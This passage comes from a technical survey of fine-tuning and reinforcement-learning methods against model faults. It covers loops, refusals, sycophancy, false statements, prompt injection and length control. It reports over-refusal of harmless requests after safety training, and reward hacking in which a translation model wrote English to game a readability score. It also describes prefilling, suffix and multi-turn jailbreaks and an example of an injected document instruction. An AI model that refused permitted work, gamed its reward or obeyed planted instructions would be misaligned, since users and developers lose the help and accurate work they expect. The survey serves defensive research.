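DRY, a popular alternative, increases the penalty exponentially as the repeated passage grows. But it resets its count at certain tokens, such as line breaks, which are especially common in structured output. If a loop never has more than $g$ tokens between resets, the penalty cannot exceed $\lambda b^{\,g-1-a}$, where $\lambda$ scales the penalty, $b$ sets its growth rate and $a$ is the length of repetition allowed without penalty. With $\lambda = 0.8$, $b = 1.75$, $a = 2$ and $g = 6$, the maximum is about 4.3. This breaks the lock at 0.999 but not the one at 0.9999, however long the loop continues. On five models, an addition to DRY eliminated loops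 that ran to the output limit, without reducing reasoning accuracy relative to DRY.

A different intervention adds the opening words of a final answer when the model's reasoning budget runs out, so that the model gives an answer. In jiguack's test on 49 competition problems, this raised accuracy from 55.1% to 71.4%. The model solved eight more problems and still solved all the ones it had solved before. The intervention doesn't prevent loops or save the tokens they use, but it suits applications where only the final answer matters.

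### Preference pairs and rewards against loops

Developers already running DPO and GRPO can target loops in both. Liquid AI's January 2026 post *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes doing this for a small reasoning model. For each prompt in the DPO stage, the model generated five answers with random sampling and one with greedy decoding. A language-model judge scored the answers, and the best one became the chosen answer. If any answer looped, a looping answer became the rejected one, regardless of its score. Otherwise, the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected one.

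During the later RLVR stage, the company added a penalty for repeated word sequences early in training. It measured looping after each stage on the same kind of prompts:

| Stage completed | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, before SFT | 15.74% |
| SFT | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| RLVR | 0.36% |

SFT on example reasoning barely changed the looping rate. DPO then removed 71% of the remaining loops, and RLVR removed 92% of those left after DPO. The low final rate shows that a developer can nearly eliminate loops without training on single tokens. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of the repetition penalty. RLVR also rewarded correct answers, which a looping model often fails to reach, and the released model merged checkpoints from several training branches.

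The figures do not show which method is best, because Liquid AI tested the methods on different models, but the effort each requires is easier to compare. DPO pairs and reward penalties add little work to stages that a developer already plans to run. If loops remain after those stages, FTPO can target them in a few hours, without the repeated sampling and reward tuning that reinforcement learning needs.

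Single-token training also suits some faults other than repetition. *TLPO* (2026) applies a related method to language confusion, in which a model answers in the wrong language. It finds positions where errors tend to start, tries alternative tokens there, and trains the model to avoid those that lead to errors. It reports more consistent language use without losing accuracy on other tasks. A program can find where a language switch or a loop starts, but flattery and false statements seldom have such a clear starting point because they often depend on the meaning of a whole answer.

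## Losses for refusals, sycophancy, false statements and prompt injection

Developers train against refusals, sycophancy, false statements and prompt injection using whole answers or whole sentences, because these failures have no single token to correct. For example, "I can't help with that" is right for some requests and wrong for others. Much of the work is choosing which answers to compare.

### Refusing harmful requests

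Chat models usually refuse plainly harmful requests, but jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusal, often work. In one kind, the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO is poorly suited to training against such attacks.

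DPO's push on the refusal weakens as the margin grows, even when the margin grows only because the harmful answer has become less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used, the push starts at 0.25. If the harmful answer's log-ratio falls to −10 while the refusal's stays at 0, the margin is 5 and the push drops to about 0.003, although the refusal is no more probable than before training. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can also move probability to answers outside the pair. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO made refusals after a harmful opening less probable than they were in the original model.

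Their alternative, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), gives the two jobs to separate terms. With the refusal as the chosen answer $y_c$ and the harmful answer as the rejected one $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x, y_{r,<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

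The first term is SFT on the refusal, but the refusal follows the opening of the harmful answer, $y_{r,<k}$, cut off at a random point. This trains the model to stop partway through such an answer. The second term is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which resembles DPO without a chosen answer and is meant to make the model unlearn the harmful content.

Both terms start with a push of 1. When the harmful answer's log-ratio reaches −10, the push against it has shrunk to about 0.013, while the push towards the refusal is still 1. This matters because Zhao and colleagues also tried a constant push against the harmful answers, and it badly damaged the model's general abilities.

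A weighted version, W-DOOR, multiplies the first term at each refusal token by

$$w_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t})}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\pi^*$ is a model that has already had safety training, for example with DPO. In the main experiments, $\tau = 5$. If the safer model makes "cannot" 32 times as probable as the reference model does, the token's weight is $32^{1/5} = 2$. A token equally probable in both models gets a weight of 1. The aim is to concentrate the training on words that turn an answer towards refusal.

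The training set had 400 harmful prompts and 400 ordinary instructions. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy that Zhao and colleagues had deliberately trained to comply wrote the harmful answers. The safety loss had a weight of 0.2, and the anchor term, SFT on the ordinary instructions, had 0.8. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns show how often attacks succeeded. HellaSwag tests common-sense reasoning, and the last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

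| Training | Prefilling | Added suffix | Several turns | HellaSwag | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |

SFT on refusals after harmful openings achieved 93% of W-DOOR's improvement against prefilling without the unlearning term or the token weights, so most of that improvement came from the training data. The new loss mattered more against suffix attacks, which use an automated search to find strings to append to the prompt. On a second model, Gemma-2-2B, SFT reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 19.0% to 15.6%, while W-DOOR reduced it to 10.3%.

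The token weights also led to more refusals of harmless requests. On both models, W-DOOR refused 44.0% of them, compared with 40.7% for DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the randomly cut openings contain nothing harmful, so the model learns to refuse after harmless text. General ability held up better on Llama than on Gemma, where W-DOOR lost 2.9 points on HellaSwag and DPO lost 5.8.

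The evidence on other attacks is weaker. The multi-turn test for Llama has 94 conversations, so the improvement from 52.1% to 44.7% is a difference of seven conversations. Zhao and colleagues built the suffix attacks against the original model, so the results don't show how well W-DOOR would resist suffixes built against it. They also didn't test DPO with an SFT term on the refusals, which would also have kept training the model to produce them.

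### Sycophancy and consistency training

A sycophantic model abandons a correct answer to agree with a user who suggests a wrong one. The model can often answer correctly when the user offers no opinion, so its own answers can serve as training data. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to respond to a "wrapped" prompt, which contains a misleading cue, as it would to the "clean" prompt without the cue. For example, the clean prompt might ask for 2 + 2 and give two options, and the wrapped prompt would add that the user likes the wrong option.

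The output version, called Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), comes from earlier work. The model answers the clean prompt, and one pass of SFT then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{clean}} \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}).$$

The loss is ordinary SFT, and only the combination of prompt and answer is unusual.

The activation version, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), uses a new loss and no answers at all. At each layer, a model holds a vector of internal values for every token. The vectors for the question also reflect the text before it, including any cue. ACT pulls them towards the values they have when the cue is absent:

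$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,l}\ \big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\text{init},t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $l$. The clean vectors come from the model before training and stay fixed. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

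Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching these vectors would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and overwrote its internal values with those from the clean prompts. The model then resisted the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so the loss covers all layers.

They compared both versions with DPO and with SFT on older answers. DPO used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the chosen one and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. The older answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model than most of the models being trained. In each cell below, the first figure shows how often the model resisted a wrong suggestion on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and the second shows its accuracy on the same questions without suggestions.

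| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% / 61.0% | 67.8% / 81.4% | 86.0% / 90.3% |
| SFT on older answers | 61.8% / 52.8% | 73.0% / 79.7% | 81.4% / 66.4% |
| DPO | 72.0% / 60.9% | 72.5% / 82.9% | 73.0% / 89.6% |
| ACT | 64.0% / 58.6% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% |
| BCT | 61.7% / 61.6% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

BCT raised resistance on all five models in the study, and its largest loss in accuracy was 1.2 points, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. ACT did about as well on the Gemma models. On Flash, ACT's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The source of the training text also matters, since training Flash on answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered its accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic.

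DPO gave the best result on the smallest model and the worst on Flash, where resistance fell by 13 points. Irpan and colleagues do not explain the drop. Flash may already have ignored most of the cues, so that many pairs contained two correct answers. Razin and colleagues found that DPO on pairs of similar answers can make good answers less probable.

The two consistency losses, BCT and ACT, led to similar scores but changed the models in different ways. Training with BCT moved the internal values on the two prompts further apart, even as the answers became more alike, and training with ACT barely reduced BCT's loss.

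Every suggestion in this test was wrong, so a model that ignored users entirely would get a perfect score for resistance. But a user may offer a correct answer or a good argument, which the model should take into account. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might have learned to ignore too much. The test also consists of multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about other forms of sycophancy, such as praising a bad essay. Consistency training also teaches the model to repeat whatever it does on the clean prompt, including its mistakes.

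### Refusing harmless requests

The same study shows that fixing one fault can cause the opposite fault. Irpan and colleagues applied consistency training to jailbreaks. The clean prompt was a harmful request, and the wrapped prompt was the same request inside a jailbreak. They kept only the cases where the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The right response to every example was to refuse. In this experiment, the older answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash came from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

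| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that worked, ClearHarm | Jailbreaks that worked, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| SFT on older answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

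BCT and DPO stopped most of the jailbreaks but made the model refuse many harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell by 25 points with BCT and 34 with DPO. ACT reduced that share less, but it also gave much less protection against jailbreaks. It still lost eight points on XSTest, though that is only seven of the test's 86 prompts. Combining BCT and ACT gave about the same results as BCT alone.

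The harmless prompts in these tests are deliberately hard, so a model would refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests than of these. Part of the damage also comes from how Irpan and colleagues chose among training runs. They picked the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on separate validation tests, and some of the runs they rejected protected less but also refused fewer harmless prompts.

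Training on the model's own answers wasn't clearly better here. The model answered more harmless WildJailbreak requests after SFT on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after BCT. Gemini 2.0 Flash was only one generation behind the model being trained, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, which supplied the old answers in the sycophancy test, was further behind. The age of the answers may therefore matter less than how much worse they are than the trained model's own.

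The usual remedy for needless refusals is to add harmless prompts that look harmful. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods by themselves. In preference data, the remedy requires pairs in both directions, as Yin and colleagues used for tool calls. When a user asks for help breaking into a stranger's account, the refusal is chosen over the compliant answer. When a user asks how to kill a frozen computer process, the helpful answer is chosen over the refusal.

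A small calculation shows why the training data needs both harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a reward model is trained on pairs with the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are its scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and it gives every refusal a score of 2 and every compliant answer a score of 0. If all the prompts are harmful, its loss is only 0.127, so training does little to make its scores depend on the request. If half the prompts are harmless, its loss on those is 2.127 and the average is 1.127, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by scoring every answer the same. It can get below 0.693 only if its scores depend on whether the request is harmful.

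The same argument applies to DPO, which would train the language model on these pairs directly. A reward model trained on the pairs affects the language model through the scores it gives during later reinforcement learning. NVIDIA used a 235-billion-parameter reward model in this way when it trained Nemotron 3 Nano with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Any bias towards refusal in the reward model would carry over into the language model, so a developer should test the reward model on harmless requests before using it.

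### False statements

When an answer mixes true and false sentences, DPO training makes the false ones more probable if the answer is chosen and the true ones less probable if it is rejected. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes both errors by excluding from the comparison any false sentences in the chosen answer and any true sentences in the rejected one.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 32 answers to each question, and a separate model, ANAH-v2, checked every sentence. Sentences that contradicted the facts or that ANAH-v2 could not verify counted as false, while sentences without factual claims counted as true. The answer with the largest share of true sentences became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected answer.

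The mask works like the token masks described earlier but applies to whole sentences. Only true sentences in the chosen answer and false sentences in the rejected one count towards the margin. Suppose training raises the log-ratio of a false sentence in the chosen answer from 0 to 2 and changes nothing else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ordinary DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, which rewards the model for the falsehood, while the masked loss stays at 0.693.

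Gu and colleagues tested the models on 177 questions about topics that did not appear in training. They scored the answers with ANAH-v2 and with FactScore, which breaks an answer into small claims and reports the share that are correct. The last two rows show Mask-DPO with different training answers.

| Training | True sentences | False sentences | Share true, ANAH-v2 | Share true, FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
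| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO without the mask | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| Mask-DPO, answers from another model | 419 | 297 | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Mask-DPO, chosen answers written with a reference document | 877 | 1,347 | 39.4% | 16.2% |

DPO without the mask removed more than half of the false sentences but also slightly reduced the number of true ones. With the mask, the number of true sentences rose by 19%, which is consistent with ordinary DPO suppressing true statements in rejected answers. Even so, unmasked DPO achieved about two thirds of the total improvement, regardless of the scorer.

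The size of the improvement depends heavily on the scorer. The gain is 28 points on ANAH-v2, but Gu and colleagues also used ANAH-v2 to choose the training pairs, so the model may have learned to score well on that particular checker. The gain is six points on FactScore, which they didn't use to build the pairs. They acknowledge the risk and argue that serious exploitation is unlikely because the two scorers agree.

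The last row of the table shows that better-looking data can lead to worse results. To improve the chosen answers, Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document while it wrote them, but not while it wrote the rejected ones. After training, the model wrote more than twice as many sentences as the original, and most of them were false. It may have learned to write in the detail that the document made possible, without having the knowledge to get that detail right. Training on another model's answers also worked less well than training on the model's own.

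Covering more topics also raised the score. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics, the same amount of data, gave 65.0%. A developer with a fixed fact-checking budget would therefore do better to spread it across more topics.

On a separate task, writing biographies, FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The average number of false facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of true facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Part of the improvement therefore came from saying less. FactScore does not penalize this because it is based on the share of facts that are true, but users who want a complete biography might see it as a loss.

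The effects on other skills were mixed. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.2% on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and from 26.8% to 31.8% on GPQA, which has difficult science questions. It fell by one to two and a half points on two coding tests, and from 52.7% to 47.7% on the harder MATH set. Gu and colleagues call the declines slight, but the model's number of correct answers on MATH fell by almost a tenth. They did not report these scores for unmasked DPO, so it is unclear whether the mask contributed to the changes.

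### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in a web page, email or document that a model reads for a user, and the model obeys the instruction when it should only process it as part of the text. Unlike a jailbreak, the attack doesn't need a malicious user. The injected request may also be harmless in itself, so training the model to refuse bad requests would not stop the attack.

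*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) treats prompt injection as a preference problem. Suppose the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in a document, and the document contains "Omelette" followed by the question "What are the origins of yoga?" The chosen answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga. A program can build such pairs from any instruction dataset by inserting one example's instruction into another's data, so nobody has to label them.

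Earlier defences used SFT on the chosen answer alone. Chen and colleagues argue that this leaves the task underspecified, because the model never learns what a bad answer looks like. They trained with ordinary DPO instead. They reported that hand-written injections no longer worked at all, and that the strongest attack they tried on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded 8% of the time. They found the model about as useful as before.

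That last finding did not hold in larger tests. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the resulting model on agent tasks, in which it calls tools or browses the web. On AgentDojo, a set of tool-using tasks, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only half a point, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed almost all of the damage.

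One cause was that SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model could learn to ignore whatever instruction comes last. In AgentDojo, the user's own request often comes last, after a list of instructions from the developer. In one example, the user asked the model to read a file about rent and adjust a payment, and the trained model returned an empty answer.

*Meta-SecAlign* keeps the DPO loss and changes the pairs in two ways. It puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data in the prompt. It also replaces the answers, which came from an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with the model's own answers, generated before training. The model answers the legitimate request without the injection to produce the chosen answer, and the injected request alone to produce the rejected one. Because it never sees the two requests together, it doesn't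 need to resist injections to generate these pairs.

The table shows each change separately. WASP is a web-browsing test. The last two columns give the success rates of fixed attacks on InjecAgent, which tests tool-using agents, and SEP, which tests instruction following.

| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | AgentDojo tasks completed | WASP tasks completed | InjecAgent attacks | SEP attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
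| None | 86.3% | 59.8% | 62.2% | 53.8% | 99.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.8% | 6.2% | 45.9% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Own answers, injections always last | 82.1% | 15.5% | 48.6% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Old model's answers, varied positions | 85.9% | 15.5% | 48.6% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5's answers, varied positions | 85.8% | 57.7% | 59.5% | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 85.9% | 84.5% | 59.5% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Neither change was enough by itself. With only one of them, the model completed 15.5% of the AgentDojo tasks. The low attack success rates in those rows are also weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because an agent that does nothing is unlikely to follow injected instructions.

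Training on GPT-5's answers preserved most of the model's usefulness but gave much weaker protection. The answers were high quality, so the more likely problem is that their style differed from the model's own. Much of the DPO training could then have gone into changing style, although the comparison does not test this directly. Another model's answers also worked less well in Mask-DPO.

Chen and colleagues traced the rise from 59.8% to 84.5% on AgentDojo to two faults in the original Llama model, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept restarting its calls. Training happened to remove both faults, for reasons they could not determine, so other developers should not expect the same gain. On three other models, with 4 to 109 billion parameters, the AgentDojo score fell by one to two points. On the largest Qwen model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, the success rate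 of attacks in AgentDojo fell from 26.7% before training to 2.2% after.

Training a model to ignore instructions in documents might also leave it unable to work with them, for instance when a user wants a list of commands rewritten. Chen and colleagues asked the model to paraphrase imperative sentences without carrying them out. The trained model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original.

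Stronger attacks that adapt to the trained model have since succeeded against such defences far more often than the fixed attacks in these tests.

### Whether the loss or the data made the difference

Some of these methods changed the formula, while others kept a standard loss and changed what it compared:

| Method | Loss | Data |
|---|---|---|
| DOOR and W-DOOR | SFT and NPO instead of DPO, with optional token weights | Refusals after harmful openings |
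| BCT | Ordinary SFT | The model's own answers, moved to prompts with a cue |
| ACT | New loss on internal values | Pairs of prompts without answers |
| Mask-DPO | DPO with some sentences left out | The model's own answers, checked sentence by sentence |
| SecAlign | Ordinary DPO | Answers to the real and the injected request |
| Meta-SecAlign | Ordinary DPO | Varied positions and the model's own answers |

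Changes to the data had larger effects than changes to the loss wherever an experiment separated the two. In Mask-DPO, the mask added nine points to the share of true sentences, but changing how the model wrote the chosen answers, with the mask in place, moved the score by 38 points. *Meta-SecAlign* turned a nearly useless agent into a working one without changing the loss. For sycophancy, the new activation loss did no better overall than SFT on well-chosen answers, and SFT is easier to add to an existing training system.

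The new losses were still useful in two cases. The mask uses information about which sentences are false, which ordinary DPO discards, and DOOR's extra term gave protection against suffixes that SFT on the same refusals did not. A developer facing one of these faults would do best to start with a standard loss, answers generated by the model being trained, and examples where the opposite behaviour is right. If the fault persists, a new term is worth trying, and comparing it with the standard loss on identical data will show whether it helps.

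## Adding a targeted reward to GRPO

In GRPO, developers usually target a fault by changing how they score the model's answers. The simplest design is a weighted sum, which adds a second reward to the main one. With a gate, an answer receives the second reward only if it scores well on the main one. A developer can also ask the model for a second output after its answer and score that output separately.

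### Length control in Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA used both a weighted sum and a gate to discourage needless length in Nemotron 3 Nano. During reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model's reasoning quickly grew longer, even though the reward model scored only the final answers. The model was using more computation to get better scores on chat prompts that usually don't need long reasoning.

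For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. The reward model compared each answer with its neighbours in a circle, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. It scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the average of an answer's scores became its base reward. NVIDIA then adjusted this reward for the length of the reasoning, $\ell_i$:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(w_i - \bar{w}),$$

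where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, $\bar{w}$ is the group's average $w$, and $\lambda = 0.5$. A second adjustment of the same form covers the length of the final answer.

Suppose three answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning. Their values of $w$ are 1, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.5, so the adjustments are +0.25, 0 and −0.25. These sum to zero, so the group's average reward doesn't change. Since the adjustments compare answers to the same prompt, answers to a hard problem don't lose reward merely because they are all long. But small differences in length count as much as large ones, so lengths of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens would produce the same adjustments.

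GRPO's normalization can then strengthen or remove the adjustment. If all three answers have a base reward of 4, they differ only in length, and their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 for any positive $\lambda$. If the base rewards are 3, 4 and 5, with the longest answer the best, the adjusted rewards are 3.25, 4 and 4.75. The advantages are then −1.22, 0 and +1.22, the same as without length control. So $\lambda$ alone does not determine how strongly training favors shorter answers.

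NVIDIA's gated reward gives a conciseness bonus of 0.5 to the response with the shortest reasoning, but only if that response's base reward reaches the 80th percentile of its group (roughly the top four in a group of 16). The response with the shortest final answer can earn a similar bonus. If length and quality were unrelated, each bonus would apply to about a quarter of prompts.

NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. It doesn't report how much of this result came from the length adjustments and how much from the bonuses.

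### Information lost in a sum

Suppose a scorer runs two checks on each answer and gives one point for each check passed. In a group of two answers, one might fail both checks while the other passes one or both:

| Totals in the group | GRPO advantages | Advantages with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

GRPO divides by the spread of the totals, so passing two checks counts no more than passing one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call this a collapse of the reward signal. (They give the GRPO values as ±0.7071 because they use the other common version of the standard deviation.)

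Their method normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i} - \mu_1}{s_1} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i} - \mu_2}{s_2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $s_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the first reward, and $\mu_2$ and $s_2$ those of the second. GDPO then rescales the results over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Without this rescaling, training sometimes failed to converge.

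Normalizing rewards separately does not recover every distinction between answers. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers and two checks, where the first two answers pass only one check and the third passes only the other. They argue that GDPO provides a signal here and GRPO does not, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so the combined advantages are still zero.

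*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalizing each reward separately, for a different reason. It showed that the reward with the largest standard deviation dominates a sum. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$. In large groups, the first reward's correlation with the advantage is then $1/5.1 \approx 0.20$, and the second's is $5/5.1 \approx 0.98$. Normalizing the rewards separately makes both correlations about 0.71. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same problem as a hidden change in weights, in which normalizing the sum shrinks the influence of the less variable reward by the ratio of the two standard deviations.

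When the targeted fault is rare, normalizing its penalty separately can also cancel the training signal against ordinary wrong answers. In the earlier group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, suppose again that the fourth answer loops. The normalized loop penalty is +0.58 for each answer without a loop and −1.73 for the looped one, whether the original penalty was 0.5 or 5. Adding these values to the correctness advantages with equal weights gives 2.31, 0, 0 and −2.31. The two ordinary wrong answers now have an advantage of zero, so GRPO no longer discourages them. With a weight of 0.25 on the loop penalty, they get −0.43 and the looped answer gets −1.01, so GRPO discourages both wrong answers and loops.

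### Results with separate normalization

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on a function-calling benchmark rose from 17.9% before training to 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. The share of outputs in the correct format rose from 4.7% to 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. On the 3-billion-parameter version, GDPO beat GRPO by less: 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

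They also tried removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, a simpler change that also distinguishes totals of 1 from totals of 2, but 0% of the resulting model's outputs had the correct format. *SAW* (2026) reports another problem with ordinary GRPO on the same task, which is that correctness levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. Its method therefore adjusts the reward weights during training.

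The translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues shows that summing rewards can fail badly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. A separate language model then compared translations from before and after this training.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against the untrained model |
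|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score penalizes difficult Japanese words. Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid these words and eventually wrote in English, which contains none of them. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. The same model had a similar problem with Chinese. GRPO raised the share of outputs in other languages from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO reduced it to 5.6%.

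Ichihara and colleagues then closed the loophole by adding a large penalty for any output that a language detector did not identify as Chinese. With the penalty, only 1.2% of GRPO's outputs and 0.6% of MO-GRPO's were in other languages, and their win rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. In a test on Japanese, putting the rewards on a fixed common scale prevented the problem about as well as normalizing them for every group. Separate normalization is therefore most useful when nobody has found the loophole yet, since a developer who already knows about it can do nearly as well by fixing the scorer.

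When two rewards conflict, equalizing their influence can leave the model almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that gives long answers higher scores with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. After training with MO-GRPO, Llama's score from the reward model was 5.28, compared with 5.26 before, and its length score stayed at 0.42. They regard this as the right outcome for conflicting goals. But a developer who cares more about one goal has to weight the rewards unequally, which Ichihara and colleagues did not test.

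### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

Normalization does not decide which goal comes first. Suppose a mathematics model earns one point for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. A gate pays the length point only if the answer is correct:

| Answer | Sum of rewards | Sum with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
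| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Without the gate, a short wrong answer gets as much reward as a long correct one. Since writing less is easier than solving hard problems, the model can first stop writing long solutions. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The length reward became nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO later recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO, whose correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps.

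On a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly did. For GRPO, normalization may explain part of this. When the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so normalization cancels the weight, as in the Nemotron example. With the gate, wrong answers can't earn the length point, and lowering the weight steadily increased the number of answers over the limit.

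The table compares the designs on the 7-billion-parameter model. The averages cover the AIME competition problems and four other mathematics tests.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
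| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

Without the gate, training made the model worse at the hardest problems. AIME accuracy also ended below its starting value for the two other models in the study, whichever method Liu and colleagues used. With the gate and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model gained accuracy and kept most of its answers within the limit. The gate did little to improve GRPO's average accuracy, so combining the gate with GDPO worked better than either change alone.

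Applying the targeted reward only to correct answers suits length and style, which matter mainly when the answer is right. It is a poor choice for looping or invented tool calls, because these faults often appear in wrong answers, and a wrong answer with the fault would get the same reward as one without it.

In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues added a separate reward, with no gate, for programs that compile and run without an error. With GDPO, the share of faulty programs on one test set, CodeContests, fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of test cases passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. The reward also reduced errors on the other three sets, but the pass rate fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points. With three rewards, GDPO largely lost its earlier lead over GRPO in pass rate, though its programs still had fewer errors.

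### A yes-or-no reward for factual accuracy

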